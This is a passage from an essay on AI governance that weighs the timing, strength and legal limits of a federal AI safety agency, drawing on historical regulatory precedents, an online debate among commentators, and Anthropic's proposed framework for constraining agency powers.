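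Critics have a good reply to the argument from timing, that creating an agency early gives legislators something to expand in the next crisis. American drug regulation grew this way. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, mainly to stop companies from selling adulterated or mislabelled products. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and the FDA had already kept it off the American market, but the scandal helped legislators pass an effectiveness requirement that some of them had wanted beforehand.

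Ball predicted something similar for AI. When Trump signed the June order, Ball wrote that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" (quoted in the Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*). The government was restricting a model within two weeks, but it can't have built that expansion on the order's testing scheme, which didn't exist yet.

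Refusing to create an agency also provides little protection, because Congress can create one quickly in a crisis. It set up the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. A government that already has experienced regulators may also handle an emergency better. Chatham House attributes the success of the response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to regulators and legal frameworks that were already in place.

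These cases don't establish that early laws are narrower than late ones, but they do support building some things earlier than others. An office that can test models and understand the results will be useful in almost any crisis, and it has little power that a crisis could expand. The power to block releases is easier to misuse and harder to design before anyone knows what the danger looks like. A Lawfare piece gives cautious legislators the opposite advice, arguing that they are more likely to go wrong by acting too soon than too late. It also recommends limiting how long any new rules last and guarding against creep, which is sensible whichever side is right about timing.

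### An agency that does too little

Supporters of an agency should worry at least as much that it will be weak. A government can underfund a safety body, or silence it, as the White House did when it told the US centre to stop publishing its tests. It can also make the body promote the industry. Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, but Congress originally made that agency responsible for promoting aviation as well as keeping it safe, and dropped the promotional duty only in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people.

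Tabarrok argues that governments will race to build military AI whatever rules they impose on companies, so regulation would slow useful civilian AI and leave the most dangerous uses alone. He cites the example of governments building enormous nuclear arsenals while regulating civilian nuclear power into stagnation.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that governments have to try regulation despite its record, because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) Ngo distrusted this form of argument. He argued that if someone thinks disaster is nearly certain, their best remaining hope is that they are wrong, so they should avoid drastic action that could spoil a situation that would otherwise have turned out well.

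Kokotajlo answered that the same objection would rule out surgery on a patient who would probably die without it. The comparison is only partly fair, because surgeons know how earlier patients fared and nobody has a record of AI agencies preventing or causing catastrophes. He also said that he had thought regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, which had made him question whether his efforts were helping.

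His proposals reflect that fear. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their most capable internal systems can do and why they think those systems will behave as intended. At the other extreme, he would confine AGI research to a single United Nations project in which many countries voted on each major training run. He would also welcome a pause, partly because a simple rule is harder to corrupt than a complicated one. The minimal proposal needs only a small office with little power to abuse. The United Nations project would be harder for any one company to capture, but if it went wrong there would be no rival project to turn to.

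Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusts governments for ignoring the long term would trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the future, because it affects what they can sell their assets for. A retiring farmer won't ruin the soil in his last season, since that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell. cousin_it thought this argument went too far, because democracy would be pointless if representatives cared only about themselves.

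The farm example also fits extinction poorly. The farmer bears the loss from ruined soil, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill own no shares in the company that caused it, so its share price leaves out nearly all of the harm. Tabarrok accepted that companies' incentives are badly flawed too, but still asked whether anyone can rely on governments to improve them. An agency that politicians can underfund or redirect is a weak reason to think so.

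An under-resourced agency could do harm, because Congress could cite it as a reason to override stronger state laws such as California's. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks Congress not to override state laws unless it enacts federal rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures against catastrophic risk.

### Limits written in advance

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, also shows how a legislature might try to prevent creep. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and have large revenues or research budgets. An agency could act on four listed risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

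The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on access to existing models. Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to go to court for any of these remedies. If a catastrophe were imminent, a temporary order could take effect at once but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency should have to identify one of four violations before acting, and that its own officials' belief that a model is dangerous shouldn't be enough. Three of the violations concern missing reports, unqualified or biased evaluators, and evaluators who didn't get enough time or access. The fourth is a finding, by the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. Under these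 rules, officials who wanted to take Fable 5 offline would have had to identify one of these violations and get a judge's agreement.

Anthropic is proposing rules for itself and its competitors, and Amodei says it will spend substantial money supporting them. Court hearings and a right of appeal would help any developer that had fallen out with the government, as Anthropic had. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects in general to safety standards that developers set alone, because companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. But few companies ask for a law that could block their most profitable product. Anthropic's stake in the rules is a good reason to check the details, some of which are looser than they first appear.

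Anthropic expects that the list of risks "may need to be adjusted over time" but doesn't specify who would adjust it. If the agency could do so by regulation, the list would be only a starting point. The limits on the agency's discretion could weaken too. Anthropic hopes that a government body will eventually be able to do the independent evaluators' job, and perhaps replace them. Officials might then be able to act on their own finding that a model was dangerous. Anthropic also presents the safeguards as options for legislators to mix and match, so Congress could give the agency the power to block models without requiring it to go to court.

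Congress could fix most of this by reserving changes to the list for itself and by keeping the people who evaluate models separate from those who bring cases. Making the limits survive a real emergency would be harder. In a single day in March 1933, Congress approved President Roosevelt's closing of the banks and extended the wartime trade law he had relied on to peacetime emergencies. Decades later, it legalised much of President George W. Bush's secret surveillance after the fact.

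Limits have sometimes held. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in 1952. Several justices relied on the fact that Congress had considered giving presidents this power five years earlier and decided not to. The mill owners had the money to sue and could point to a clear record of what Congress had refused.

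AI developers could bring the same kind of case if a statute stated plainly what the agency may not do. Mission creep into speech or hiring would most affect users and small companies, who would find it harder to bring a case, so the statute would have to give them a right to sue as well. After an AI disaster, though, legislators would probably remove whatever limits seemed to be in the way. The original statute couldn't prevent this, but an expiry date on whatever they add would at least force another vote once people had calmed down.
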